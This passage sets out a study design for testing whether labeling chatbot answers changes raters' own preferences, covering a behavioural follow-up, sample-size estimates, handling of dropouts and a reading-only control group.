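Some labelers might recognize the plain page as similar to their old job and answer as they did there. To check, the company could let everyone try a balanced chatbot and a direct one, then keep one for a month at no charge. If people who had labeled also kept the balanced chatbot more often, that would be better evidence of a lasting change, since they would have to use the one they chose.

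The number of people needed depends on how much they differ. Suppose individual shares typically vary by 20 points around their group's average. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 7-point effect of labeling on the plain page, the study would need about 130 people who labeled and 130 who did not. With both pages, it would need about 520 people in total. Finding out whether the first test had changed the effect of labeling by 7 points would take roughly four times as many. A company that mainly wants to know whether labeling changes people could save money by leaving out the two groups that take the first test.

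The company would also have to invite everyone back, including people who quit after a few days, and analyze them in their original groups. Otherwise, people who dislike balanced answers might quit early, and those who stayed would appear to have changed.

The company could also have the people who don't label read the same chatbot answers over the three weeks. If they changed as much as the labelers did, the company would have to vary what raters read, because changing how it asks for judgments would not help.
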